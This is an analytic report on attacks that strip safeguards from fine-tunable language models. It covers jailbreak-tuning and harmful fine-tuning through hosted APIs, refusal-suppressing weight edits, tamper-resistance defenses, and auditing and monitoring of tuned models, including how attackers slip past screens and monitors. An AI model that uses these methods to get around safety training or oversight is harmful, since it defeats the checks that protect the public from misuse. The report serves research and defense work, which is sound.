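The results from OpenAI and Amazon matter most for the argument from private weights, which holds only if the host rejects harmful changes. Google's results are unsurprising because it did not screen the data, but OpenAI and Amazon did and still let the harmful jobs through. Murphy and colleagues say their strongest attacks were less covert than some earlier ones, which suggests that a more careful host could have caught them.

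### Whether the tuned model still works

Training can stop a model from refusing by damaging it. A model that answers every question with fluent nonsense has a refusal rate of zero, but it would be little use to anyone planning a crime. It might even be worse than useless, because people who need help with a task they can't do themselves have trouble noticing when the help is wrong.

Dombrowski and colleagues estimate a model's dangerous capability by multiplying its accuracy by its compliance. By this measure, an attacker would gain nothing from training that doubled the model's compliance but halved its accuracy. The attacker could also use an open-weight model instead.

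A high harmfulness score does not settle the matter, even on a test like StrongREJECT that takes account of the quality of answers. In *Illusory Safety*, one tuned open-weight model scored above 0.93 and refused only 1.7% of requests. When the researchers read its answers, they found that the quality had dropped significantly. All three groups therefore gave at least some of their tuned models ordinary tests as well. The results from 2023 were these:

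| Tuned model | Test of general ability | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 harmful examples (Qi and colleagues) | MT-Bench, answers rated 1 to 10 | 8.00 | 7.46 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, 10 harmless-looking examples (Qi and colleagues) | MT-Bench | 8.00 | 6.62 |
| GPT-4, 340 examples (Zhan and colleagues) | MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 82.0% | 81.3% |
| GPT-4, 340 examples (Zhan and colleagues) | GSM8K, school mathematics | 37% | 35% |
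| GPT-4, 340 examples (Zhan and colleagues) | WinoGrande, common-sense reasoning | 85.1% | 82.1% |

Fine-tuning barely lowered GPT-4's score on the exam questions. The original GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 69.0% on the same questions, so an attacker who tuned GPT-4 would have kept nearly all of its lead over the weaker model.

GPT-3.5 Turbo fared less well. Llama-2-70b-chat, the largest open-weight model in its family, scored 6.86 on MT-Bench. GPT-3.5 Turbo still scored higher than that after the openly harmful training, but it scored lower after the harmless-looking training, which was better able to get past a strict screen. An attacker forced to use the second method might have done better to download Llama and remove its refusals.

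The effect on performance also varied by task. On a set of legal tasks, the version of GPT-3.5 Turbo trained on 100 harmful examples got worse at yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. Its score on a causation task, for example, fell from 70.9% to 59.8%. It got better at free-form answers, and correctly supplied a missing citation 7.5% of the time, up from 3.8%. In one example, it listed real court cases, while the original model had invented some. Qi and colleagues suggest that performance on a task may rise or fall depending on how well the original training covered it.

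For jailbreak-tuning, Murphy and colleagues used 570 MMLU questions, ten from each of its 57 subjects. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini performed about as well as before. GPT-4.1 mini got worse under every kind of fine-tuning in the study. A sample of this size would reveal a collapse but could miss a modest loss. For a model that answers 80% of questions correctly, the 95% margin of error is about

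1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 570) ≈ 0.033,

or 3.3 percentage points either way. The check also covered only OpenAI's models. Whether Claude 3 Haiku and the Gemini models stayed as capable is a reasonable guess, based on three results out of four from another company.

Even so, fine-tuning compares well with prompting on answer quality. Murphy and colleagues cite evaluations in which jailbreak prompts that made a model more willing to help usually made its answers substantially worse. Fine-tuning often seems to avoid this loss of quality, which makes access to it more valuable to attackers than the difference in refusals alone would suggest.

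### The "evil twin"

Murphy and colleagues argue that until someone finds safeguards that survive tampering, companies and policymakers should view releasing any fine-tunable model as also releasing its "evil twin", an equally capable model that can be used for any malicious purpose within its capabilities.

The experiments provide the strongest evidence on models' willingness to help. Nine closed models from three companies, with different safety training and screening, all lost much of their ability to refuse, and the models in the main tests scored close to the top of the scale. Anyone assessing the risk of a model that customers can fine-tune should assume that its refusals will not hold.

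"Equally capable" is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. In the MMLU check, it holds for three of the four models but not for GPT-4.1 mini. More importantly, MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as law and chemistry, and StrongREJECT does not measure whether an answer is correct or complete. None of these studies measured how well a tuned model could help someone carry out an attack. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge this and say it is hard to measure because researchers cannot try out harmful plans in the real world, and a public test of sophisticated plans could serve as an instruction manual.

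The phrase "any malicious purpose" is also broader than the data support. Apart from one comparison on a second set of prompts, the results come from a single dataset of questions and answers. The researchers did not test models working as agents, carrying out a long series of steps with tools. A model that answers one forbidden question might still refuse or fail partway through a longer task.

The models tested were the strongest that customers could fine-tune, but some were small or ageing. A version of Claude 3 Haiku with its safeguards removed, for example, would still have only that model's modest abilities. The conclusion covers "any fine-tunable model", including much more capable ones that a host might open to customers later. That part is a prediction, though a sensible one, since newer models were sometimes easier to compromise.

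The "evil twin" of a closed model, the version fine-tuned for misuse, stays with the host, which can withdraw it, so "releasing" is a poor description. Murphy and colleagues did not measure how long they would have kept access to their tuned models under real misuse. A researcher who stops after 60 test prompts gives little indication of this, because an attacker working on a serious project might send thousands of requests over several weeks, giving the host many more chances to notice.

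*Illusory Safety* concedes that the hosts could also have protected the closed models against its attacks with a simple filter on the models' output. The paper fairly criticises the hosts for apparently not using one, but this also means that the experiments tested the closed models with part of their protection missing. The developer of an open-weight model has no such defence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, still describes safeguards as much easier to remove from open-weight models, and nothing in these attacks contradicts that. *Illusory Safety* adds that a filter would stop only its relatively primitive attack, and that nobody knows how to guarantee the safety of a tunable model against more sophisticated ones.

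Their condition, "until such safeguards are discovered", has not been met for open-weight models. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) found that models built to resist harmful fine-tuning still failed against simple attacks, including some that involve no training. Hosts of closed models can act before that problem is solved. Murphy and colleagues suggest that hosts could screen data more strictly for models that lose their refusals more easily, so a model like Gemini 2.0 Flash would get a tighter check than its predecessor.

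## Which of the withheld powers would make a difference?

Withholding a power from fine-tuning customers protects a model only if attackers could do more harm with that power than without it. Murphy and colleagues brought models from three companies close to full compliance without access to the weights, so some of the withheld powers may be worth little to an attacker who only wants to remove the refusals. Researchers have used a commercial service to measure the effect of limiting training data, but they have tested direct editing and long training runs mostly on small open-weight models. They have hardly measured how monitoring and revocation affect a determined attacker.

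### Free choice of training data

Google's tuning service did not screen training data when Murphy and colleagues used it, so they could make a fairly clean comparison by training the same Gemini models with harmful data limited as a screened service would have required, and again with no limit. Lifting the limit raised the harmfulness score by around 50 percentage points, half the scale, on Gemini 1.5 Flash, but by only 10 to 20 points on Gemini 2.0 Flash.

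Data screening can therefore make a large difference, but it mattered much less for the newer model. Murphy and colleagues think this is because Gemini 2.0 Flash was so easy to alter that even the limited data took it close to the top of the scale, leaving little room for further harmful data to raise its score.

A simple curve illustrates the effect. Suppose the harmfulness score after training is

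h = 1 − e^(−s·d)

where d is the amount of harmful training and s is the model's susceptibility to it. Screening holds the attacker to a small amount d₁ instead of a large amount d₂, so it lowers the score by

e^(−s·d₁) − e^(−s·d₂)

If d₁ = 1 and d₂ = 10, in arbitrary units, screening lowers the score by 0.50 for a model with s = 0.7 and by 0.14 for a more susceptible model with s = 2. These values are invented to resemble the two Gemini models, but any curve that levels off would behave in much the same way. For a very resistant model with s = 0.01, screening lowers the score by only 0.09, because even without screening, harmful data barely changes the model. Screening of a given strictness therefore lowers the score most for models of intermediate susceptibility.

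The Gemini comparison is an imperfect measure of how much screening helps. The harmfulness score has a maximum, so the comparison would miss any further gain in accuracy or completeness from unrestricted data. The limit on the data also reflected how strict other hosts' screens were at the time, and a stricter screen might help more, even on Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Screening also affects how much skill an attack takes. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested nine attacks on 21 open-weight models, with no screening of the training data. For each attack, they searched for the settings that did the most harm while lowering the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. Plain fine-tuning on harmful data produced an average harmfulness score of 0.81 when it trained an adapter and 0.82 when it trained all the weights. The strongest form of jailbreak-tuning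 scored only slightly higher, at 0.84. On GPT-4o, where OpenAI's screening limited the data, plain harmful fine-tuning had scored about 0.35 and the best jailbreak-tuning more than twice that.

The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models, but it suggests that someone who holds the weights can use the most obvious attack, while a customer of a screened service needs a better one. Screening protects against careless or unskilled attackers, but less well once someone has published a better attack that they can copy.

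Amazon's screening rejected some of the fine-tuning jobs that Murphy and colleagues tried on Claude 3 Haiku, so their results for that model have gaps. A rejected file can also alert the host to an attacker's account, if someone there follows it up.

### Training settings and length of training

Hosts already let customers adjust the main settings, so the more useful question is whether tighter limits would protect anything.

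Murphy and colleagues tested attacks on two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. For each attack on each model, they tried four amounts of harmful data, from 10 to 100 examples, and five learning rates, and scored the model after each of five passes through the data, which gave 100 combinations. More harmful data, higher learning rates and more passes all seemed to increase harmfulness.

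The better-designed attacks scored higher than the others only when the amount of data, the learning rate and the number of passes were between the extremes. Every attack did little when all three were low and came close to the maximum when all three were high. Training on harmless data alone produced limited and fairly uniform scores at every learning rate and number of passes.

These results don't favour a limit on any single setting. The three quantities push in the same direction, so if a host restricted only the number of passes, an attacker could still adjust the other two. With harmless data, aggressive settings did not remove the refusals by themselves. This is somewhat reassuring, since it suggests that such settings mostly amplify what is in the training file.

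A cap on the learning rate has slightly better support, at least as protection against customers who damage a model's refusals by accident. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) reports that harmfulness after training on harmless-looking examples rose with the learning rate and then levelled off, and suggests a conservative rate as a simple mitigation. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the riskiest part of an ordinary instruction dataset. At a low learning rate, attacks on the resulting model succeeded 13.9% of the time, far less often than at higher rates. Neither result comes from openly harmful data, so a low rate might do less against a deliberate attack that got through screening. A low rate would also slow the learning that customers are paying for.

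Evidence conflicts on whether more training passes increase harm. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) notes that Qi and colleagues found slightly less harm after five passes than after one, while another group found that harm generally grew with more passes. Some of the disagreement may be noise, because training is expensive and researchers usually run each experiment only once, with fixed settings. Murphy and colleagues' partial test of GPT-4 is one of the few that varied the number of passes on a hosted model. After one type of jailbreak-tuning, the model refused 52% of requests after three passes, 41% after four and 48% after five. Lowering the host's limit from five passes to three would probably not have made the model much safer.

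#### Models built to resist harmful training

Settings could matter more for a model that starts with some resistance to harmful fine-tuning. Researchers have proposed many ways to train a model before release so that later harmful fine-tuning fails or ruins the model's general abilities. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) surveyed fifteen of these protections and tested six on four open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They attacked each protected model at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. Each run made three passes over 9,000 harmful examples, or 3,375 training steps, and they measured harmfulness and general ability along the way.

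All 72 protected models were more harmful after training than before. The average rise was 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1, with individual rises from 0.022 to 0.520. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, three passes removed almost all the benefit of six different protections. The protected models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the unprotected model finished at 0.528.

One combination did hold, with a protection called VAA keeping the harmfulness of Zephyr-7B at or below 0.069 throughout. But the protected model was less capable even before the attack, scoring 0.425 for general ability compared with 0.664 for ordinary Zephyr. The attack was also limited to three passes, so Zloczower and colleagues cannot tell whether VAA would have survived a longer one.

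A host can limit how long a customer trains a model, which nobody can do to someone who has downloaded the weights. But the limit would have to be tight to keep such protections working, because in most of the 72 runs harmfulness rose within the first pass, over the same stretch of training as in the unprotected model.

Hossain and colleagues tried something close to this by weakening their attack to at most 64 training steps and only a little harmful data, then adjusting two protections to withstand it. In the best case, a protection called Booster lowered Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score after the weakened attack from 0.56 to 0.07. On the base version of Llama-3-8B, Booster lowered the score only from 0.56 to 0.41. Against the full-strength attack, no version of either protection brought the score below 0.82.

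So a protection that is useless on a downloaded model may be worth having on a hosted one, if the host limits both the data and the length of training. But 64 steps is very little training. OpenAI's sample weather job takes 100, and a host that enforced a 64-step limit would turn away many of the customers it built the service for.

The host would also need to test the protection against its own training method. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced a protection called TAR and tested it against up to 26 attacks with different settings. TAR's resistance varied for some unfamiliar learning rates and for methods that train only a small set of parameters, which hosted fine-tuning usually uses. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* cautions against relying too heavily on current protections of this kind. According to Zloczower and colleagues,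 that study overturned earlier conclusions about TAR and another protection by changing details such as the random seed or the training software.

### Direct editing

Someone who holds the weights can remove refusals without training. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav tested this on models protected by TAR or by another defense, SEAM, which is designed so that harmful training damages the model's general abilities. They edited the weights to suppress a pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusals. They also tried an attack that does not change the weights, and a combination of the two. According to the paper's summary, these attacks raised success rates on protected models from below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

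Editing did most of the work. The rates for Llama-3.1-8B, before and after editing alone, were these:

| Set of harmful requests | Unprotected | With SEAM | With TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13% → 85% | 2% → 73% | 5% → 26% |
| AdvBench | 5% → 97% | 0% → 96% | 4% → 62% |
| HarmBench | 7% → 97% | 1% → 93% | 29% → 33% |

SEAM gave almost no protection against editing, while TAR gave some. The last figure in the TAR column is doubtful because that model started at 29%, not "below 10%", and elsewhere the paper gives 77% for what should be the same edited model.

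The rates also overstate how well a single edited version works, because Kuo and colleagues made up to 96 edited versions of each model and counted a request as successful if any version answered it. With a single version chosen in advance, the rate for SEAM was 58% instead of 73% on BeaverTails and 8% instead of 93% on HarmBench. Ten well-chosen versions recovered most of the full rate on average. Someone with the weights can easily make ten attempts unobserved, but an attacker who could edit a hosted model only through a service would have to make them where the host could see them.

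For a model without special protection, withholding direct editing seems to achieve little, because training removes the refusals anyway. Hossain and colleagues included an attack on internal activations, which changes no weights, and found it milder than harmful fine-tuning on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Kuo and colleagues found the reverse on BeaverTails, where editing succeeded on 99% of requests to the unprotected Llama model and ordinary fine-tuning on 77%, though either attack would be enough for most purposes.

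#### Would protections last longer behind an API?

None of these experiments put a protected model behind a screened fine-tuning API, so any answer is an inference. Kuo and colleagues note that open weights let an attacker combine and search over attacks in ways that a hosted service does not permit. A protection should therefore last somewhat longer on a hosted model.

In the same paper, Kuo and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama model protected by TAR, and the attack succeeded on 50% of requests, compared with 83% for direct editing. Against four other protections, fine-tuning succeeded on 57% to 76% of requests. If the two rates for TAR are comparable, taking away direct editing would have reduced the success rate by 33 percentage points. A model that answers half of all harmful requests is still very useful to an attacker, who can rephrase the rest.

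A host could also apply its other limits. Kuo and colleagues fine-tuned these models without having to pass a screen, and the weakened attack in *TamperBench* suggests that restricted data and short training would lower the success rate further. Several partial measures could plausibly protect a model together. But the model has to remain worth paying for, and TAR lowered the Llama model's accuracy on MMLU, the exam questions used in the earlier attack studies, from 68.0% to 47.4%. Few hosts would accept that loss. SEAM lowered accuracy by only five points, but it barely slowed ordinary fine-tuning.

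Control of the training run may be more useful to a host than protections built in beforehand. Hossain and colleagues distinguish protections applied before release from those applied during or after fine-tuning, and point out that the latter need someone who controls the process. A host can add refusals to every customer's data, as Qi and colleagues did with partial success, or try to repair a model before giving the customer its identifier. The developer of an open-weight model can do neither when others fine-tune the released weights.

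### Filters and unobserved use

Fine-tuning cannot switch off the host's filters and monitoring, but it can make their work harder.

*Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, showed that checking training examples or requests one at a time cannot be enough to prevent misuse. Davies and colleagues expect checks across many samples to be difficult. *Trojan-Speak* (Sel, He and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, found that classifiers that read text are not enough by themselves when attackers can fine-tune a model. It also found that probes of the model's internal activity help substantially but have limits.

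One benefit of private weights that remains after fine-tuning is the host's control over probes, which are small classifiers that read the intermediate numbers a model computes. The host can run a probe on every request to the tuned model, and the customer can neither inspect it nor turn it off. On a downloaded model, a probe runs only if the user wants it to.

#### Auditing a model before the customer gets it

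The host also sees both the training file and the finished model. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) tested how much this access helps. They gave an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 access to the file, the original model and the tuned model, and asked it to rate the risk from 0 to 10. The agent could read training examples, query both models, and design and run its own safety tests.

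The test set contained eight malicious models and five harmless ones, all trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning API. The malicious ones had passed the existing checks. For each combination of tools, the agent audited every model 20 times. The threshold for raising an alarm determines both how many malicious models the auditor catches and how many harmless ones it wrongly flags. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of audits of harmless models, it did as follows:

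| What the auditor could use | Malicious models detected |
|---|---|
| Questions to the models only | 1.4% |
| A standard safety test only | 19.4% |
| The training file only | 23.1% |
| All tools together | 56.2% |

Examining the tuned model and its training file together works better because the model can look safe under standard questions, and the auditor can use the file to decide what else to ask. Nobody has both for a model that someone altered at home. The result is also a reason for hosts to keep training files after a job finishes, since an investigator who later suspects a model could repeat the audit.

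Egler and colleagues acknowledge that a detection rate of 56.2% would still let many attackers through. The 1% false-alarm rate is less reliable than it looks, because it reflects a single false alarm in 100 audits (20 for each of five harmless models), and five datasets cannot represent everything that businesses train models to do. Some high scores for harmless models were also partly justified. For instance, a model tuned on a less common language sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests.

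Even taken at face value, these rates would make for a difficult service to run. Let m be the share of jobs that are malicious, t the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. The share of alarms that are genuine is

t·m / (t·m + f·(1 − m))

Suppose one job in a thousand is malicious. With t = 0.562 and f = 0.01, an auditor checking 100,000 jobs would catch 56 of the 100 malicious ones and wrongly flag about 1,000 harmless ones, so about 5% of alarms would be genuine. The host would therefore need people to investigate alarms before blocking jobs, or a stricter threshold that would miss more attacks.

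Auditing the same job several times might help. Egler and colleagues had a second agent review ten separate audits, each limited to the training file and questions to the models, and it detected 49.4% of malicious models with no false alarms. A single audit with the same tools detected 5.6%, also with no false alarms. The extra audits add cost, which matters when a whole fine-tuning job can cost a few dollars.

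#### What monitoring still gives

Monitoring later requests gives a host many chances to catch a long project. If each harmful request has an independent probability q of raising an alert, the chance of at least one alert in n requests is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is one in a thousand and the attacker makes 2,000 requests, that chance is 86%. So a fairly poor monitor could eventually catch a persistent attacker.

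The weak point is the assumption of independence. If an attacker has found a method that the monitor consistently misses, q is close to zero for every request, and sending more requests adds little to the chance of detection. The obvious response is for the host to look for patterns across an account's requests and compare them with its training file. The host can do this, but the work of Davies and colleagues gives reason to doubt that it will be easy. Training files are large, and an attacker's requests can be scattered among many harmless ones.

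Logs have some value even when the monitor detects nothing at the time, because the host can use cases discovered later to improve its screening. They are more useful if the host has verified the customer's identity, since this gives the police a person to investigate and the customer a reason not to attempt misuse.

None of the attack studies could measure deterrence, because the researchers had little to fear from being caught. Some were working with the host.

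This protection reduces customers' privacy. People fine-tune models on material they would not publish, such as medical notes, legal files or internal software. In the audits by Egler and colleagues, an AI agent read the training examples and questioned the customer's model about them. A host that looks for patterns over several months also has to keep requests for that long, and someone might steal them or a court might demand them. Automated checks reduce the number of people who see this material, but each alarm gives someone a reason to look. In the example with 100,000 jobs, about 95% of the files that reviewers opened would belong to customers who had done nothing wrong.

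Open-weight models have a legitimate privacy advantage, since a hospital that runs one on its own computers doesn't have to show its records to anyone. The same privacy protects attackers, and no technical arrangement described so far provides it to the hospital but not to them.

### Revocation and passing the model on

A host can revoke a harmful model only after detecting it. Revocation is also less useful if the attacker can easily start again with another account. That becomes harder if the host checks identities, recognises resubmitted training files, and shares what it learns with other hosts.

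Withdrawing a model also helps less the later it happens, because the host cannot take back answers the attacker has already received. It may always come too late for a task that takes a single afternoon, such as writing a batch of fraudulent messages. It should do more against a long project that needs help at many stages.

Withholding the weights file limits how far a successful attack spreads, even if it does nothing to prevent the attack. A customer who shares access to a tuned model makes the account busier and easier to notice.

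### The powers in order of evidence

The ranking below goes by how directly researchers have measured the protection that a host gains by withholding each power.

| Rank | Withheld power | Evidence that withholding it protects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Free choice of training data | A direct comparison on two hosted models, with a benefit of 10 to 50 points |
| 2 | Unobserved use | A test of audits on models from a hosted service, with about half of the malicious ones detected; no comparable test of monitoring later requests |
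| 3 | Direct editing | Clear results on protected open-weight models; little sign of a benefit for ordinary models |
| 4 | Free choice of settings and long training | Several tests on small open-weight models, with conflicting results on the number of passes; hosts withhold little of this |
| 5 | Keeping the model and passing it on | No experiment, only the fact that a host can withdraw a model and nobody can recall a file |

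The table omits a free choice of training objective because attackers have hardly needed one. Murphy and colleagues succeeded with ordinary supervised training.

Unobserved use and permanent possession probably matter more than the other withheld powers, although researchers have measured them least. Limits on data, settings and editing affect how compliant an attacker can make the model, and attackers have already come close to maximum compliance on several hosted models despite those limits. Unobserved use and permanent possession affect how long the attacker can then work, who else can use the model, and whether anyone finds out. If private weights still give substantial protection once customers can fine-tune a model, most of that protection likely comes from withholding these two powers.

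## How large is the gap that remains, and how can it be measured?

On the simplest published measure, fine-tuning alone gives an attacker most of what full control of the weights would. But that measure covers only the model's knowledge and how readily it answers, not the host's ability to monitor customers and close their accounts. The size of the remaining gap therefore depends heavily on what one counts.

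### Accuracy times compliance

The measure is the product of accuracy and compliance that Dombrowski and colleagues call effective dangerous capability:

E = a × c

The researchers knew of no test that compared a model's answers to realistic dangerous questions with experts' answers, so they measured accuracy (a) and compliance (c) separately.

They measured accuracy with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them. The software also selects whichever of A, B, C and D the model gives the highest probability, so it gets an answer even when the model would have refused. To measure compliance, they wrote 1,111 openly dangerous questions with another language model's help and used StrongREJECT's grader to decide whether each response was a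 refusal.

E therefore combines answers to two different sets of questions. An attacker cares about the chance that a model complies and is also right, which is

P(complies) × P(correct, given that it complies)

and E substitutes accuracy on harmless questions for the second factor. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that E is too high if models are worse at dangerous questions than at harmless ones.

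### Results for Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5

Dombrowski and colleagues applied the measure to two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama-3 and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5. They removed refusals by fine-tuning on 51 harmful examples and, separately, by editing the weights directly. The table gives the biology results, with E calculated from the paper's accuracy and compliance rates. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

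| Model | Accuracy, original | Compliance, original | E, original | E, fine-tuned | E, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 0.85 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.68 | no result |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.23 | no result |
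| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 0.84 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.77 | 0.82 |

The Llama results were lower in chemistry and cybersecurity but also rose with size. The largest Llama model, once fine-tuned, reached 0.64 and 0.54.

Removing the refusals hardly changed accuracy, so the difference in E before and after is roughly

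a × (c₁ − c₀)

where c₀ and c₁ are compliance before and after. For a given jump in compliance, a model that knows more gains more. This is the main reason why Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the difference widens as models grow.

Knowledge explains only part of the growth, though. Between the smallest and largest Llama models, E after fine-tuning roughly doubled, from 0.33 to 0.68, as accuracy rose by a factor of 1.5 and compliance by a factor of 1.4. In the Qwen family, much of the widening comes from differences in compliance before fine-tuning. The smallest Qwen models already complied with three quarters of dangerous requests, while the larger ones refused more often, so fine-tuning had more refusals to remove.

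The trend isn't perfectly smooth either. For fine-tuned Llama models, the difference falls from 0.53 at 8B to 0.49 at 70B because the original 70B model was already fairly compliant. The difference for Qwen levels off after 32B.

The measure also understates how much less a small model knows. Guessing at random among four choices gives an accuracy of 0.25, so a model that knew nothing and refused nothing would have an E of 0.25. Rescaling accuracy so that guessing counts as zero,

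a′ = (a − 0.25) / 0.75

takes the smallest Llama model from 0.57 to 0.43 and the largest from 0.85 only to 0.80. After fine-tuning, the largest model's E is then 2.6 times the smallest's instead of twice.

Multiple-choice accuracy also missed some of the damage. Dombrowski and colleagues had another model grade answers to 100 harmless trivia questions, and fine-tuning usually lowered the score by 10 to 30 percentage points. The 8B Llama model fell from 0.93 to 0.70, but the 405B model fell only from 0.97 to 0.92. Editing the weights directly caused almost no loss. Customers of a hosted service have to use fine-tuning, which damages the answers more, so withholding direct editing may protect a little more than the attack studies' compliance results suggest.

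All of these models had ordinary refusal training, so the figures do not cover models built to resist tampering.

### DeepSeek-R1 and three closed models

The toolkit's experiments include no closed models. The best-known direct comparison of closed and open-weight models is in FAR.AI's February 2025 report *Illusory Safety*, in which Murphy and colleagues used jailbreak-tuning on a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku.

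The open-weight model in this comparison was R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. Murphy and colleagues tried jailbreak prompts on the full R1, which has 671 billion parameters, but did not fine-tune it.

| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Almost 100% for all four models | Very few for any model |
| StrongREJECT harmfulness | 6% at most | Over 80% for all four models |

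Taken at face value, these figures show almost no gap between the open-weight model and the closed ones. Across more than 30 versions of the attack, the DeepSeek model gave seven answers even to the test request it refused most often, so it did not reliably refuse any kind of request.

The comparison is much weaker evidence for ranking the models. Each model had its own training data and jailbreak, partly because the hosts screened differently, so a difference of a few points between two models could reflect the attack rather than the model. The scores are also too close to the top of the scale to distinguish the models well.

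StrongREJECT can also misjudge the quality of answers. The open-weight model that scored above 0.93 despite its poor answers was a version of this DeepSeek model that no longer reasoned before answering. The table uses another version instead, which typically gave detailed answers, some with reasoning. In a separate test of jailbreak prompts, an automated method rewrote a harmful request into something close to harmless, and the grader still gave the answer a high harmfulness score.

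Murphy and colleagues recommend assessing a fine-tunable model as its own "evil twin". This amounts to setting c = 1, so that E is the model's accuracy. OpenAI took a similar approach when it tested its open-weight model gpt-oss before release. For a closed model, setting c = 1 gives a cautious upper limit, because it ignores anything the host does after training.

### A worked example

E can express the gap as a share, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose a closed model answers 80% of questions correctly and complies with 2% of dangerous requests. A customer fine-tunes it through an API, which slightly lowers its accuracy and raises compliance to 70%. Someone with the weights could raise compliance to 98% with no loss of accuracy. The last row describes a weaker open-weight model with its refusals fully removed.

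| Invented example | Accuracy | Compliance | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model, intact | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.016 |
| Same model after hosted fine-tuning | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.546 |
| Same model with weights in hand | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.784 |
| Weaker open model, fully altered | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.490 |

Hosted fine-tuning closes

(0.546 − 0.016) / (0.784 − 0.016) ≈ 0.69

or about 69% of the distance between the intact model and one whose weights the attacker holds. Nearly all of the remaining 31% comes from the requests that the tuned model still refuses. If a better attack raised its compliance to 95%, the share would be 94%.

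The toolkit's results give a rough check on the 69% figure. Seven models in the biology table originally refused more than half of dangerous requests and also have a result for editing. If fine-tuning represents what a customer can do and editing represents what requires the weights, fine-tuning closed between 73% and 101% of the distance between the original and edited versions of these seven models. A share above 100% means that fine-tuning did slightly better than editing. No host screened the training data in these experiments, so the shares show what the training method can do, not what a host would let through.

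The invented 0.546 is also inexact, because multiplying the two rates assumes that compliance and correctness are unrelated. Even if both rates came from the same questions, a model that is right on 78% of them and complies on 70% could do both on anywhere from 48% to 70%, depending on how much the two sets overlap.

#### A strong model partly altered and a weak one fully altered

In the example, the tuned closed model still refuses 30% of requests but scores higher than the weaker open model (0.546 versus 0.490). An attacker who could choose either would do better with the closed model as long as the open model's accuracy was below about 0.56 (0.546 divided by 0.98).

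Real models need not follow this pattern. The edited 8B Llama model has a higher E than the fine-tuned 405B model, 0.73 against 0.68. Hardly anyone would choose the 8B model to help plan a difficult project, which suggests that E overweights compliance and that multiple-choice questions are too easy to separate a good assistant from a mediocre one.

The capability gap between open and closed models depends on which models an attacker can get. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its general capability index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, includes an October estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag in cyber capabilities. An attacker who could misuse a frontier closed model would therefore gain a modest capability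 advantage over one using the best open-weight model.

The closed models that researchers have altered have no such lead over open-weight models. GPT-4.1, which Murphy and colleagues turned into a helpful-only model, scores 138 on Epoch's index. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scores higher, at 152.

### Whether the answers help

A correct answer to a test question may be of little use in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people with little laboratory experience. They worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that model how to build a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with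 the safety classifiers off.

Four of the 77 people with AI models finished the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). More people with AI succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. In the DNA assembly task, the models often gave incorrect sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

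Test scores at the time gave a very different impression. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 had already beaten 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Results on computer-based tasks also fit the test scores better. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%.

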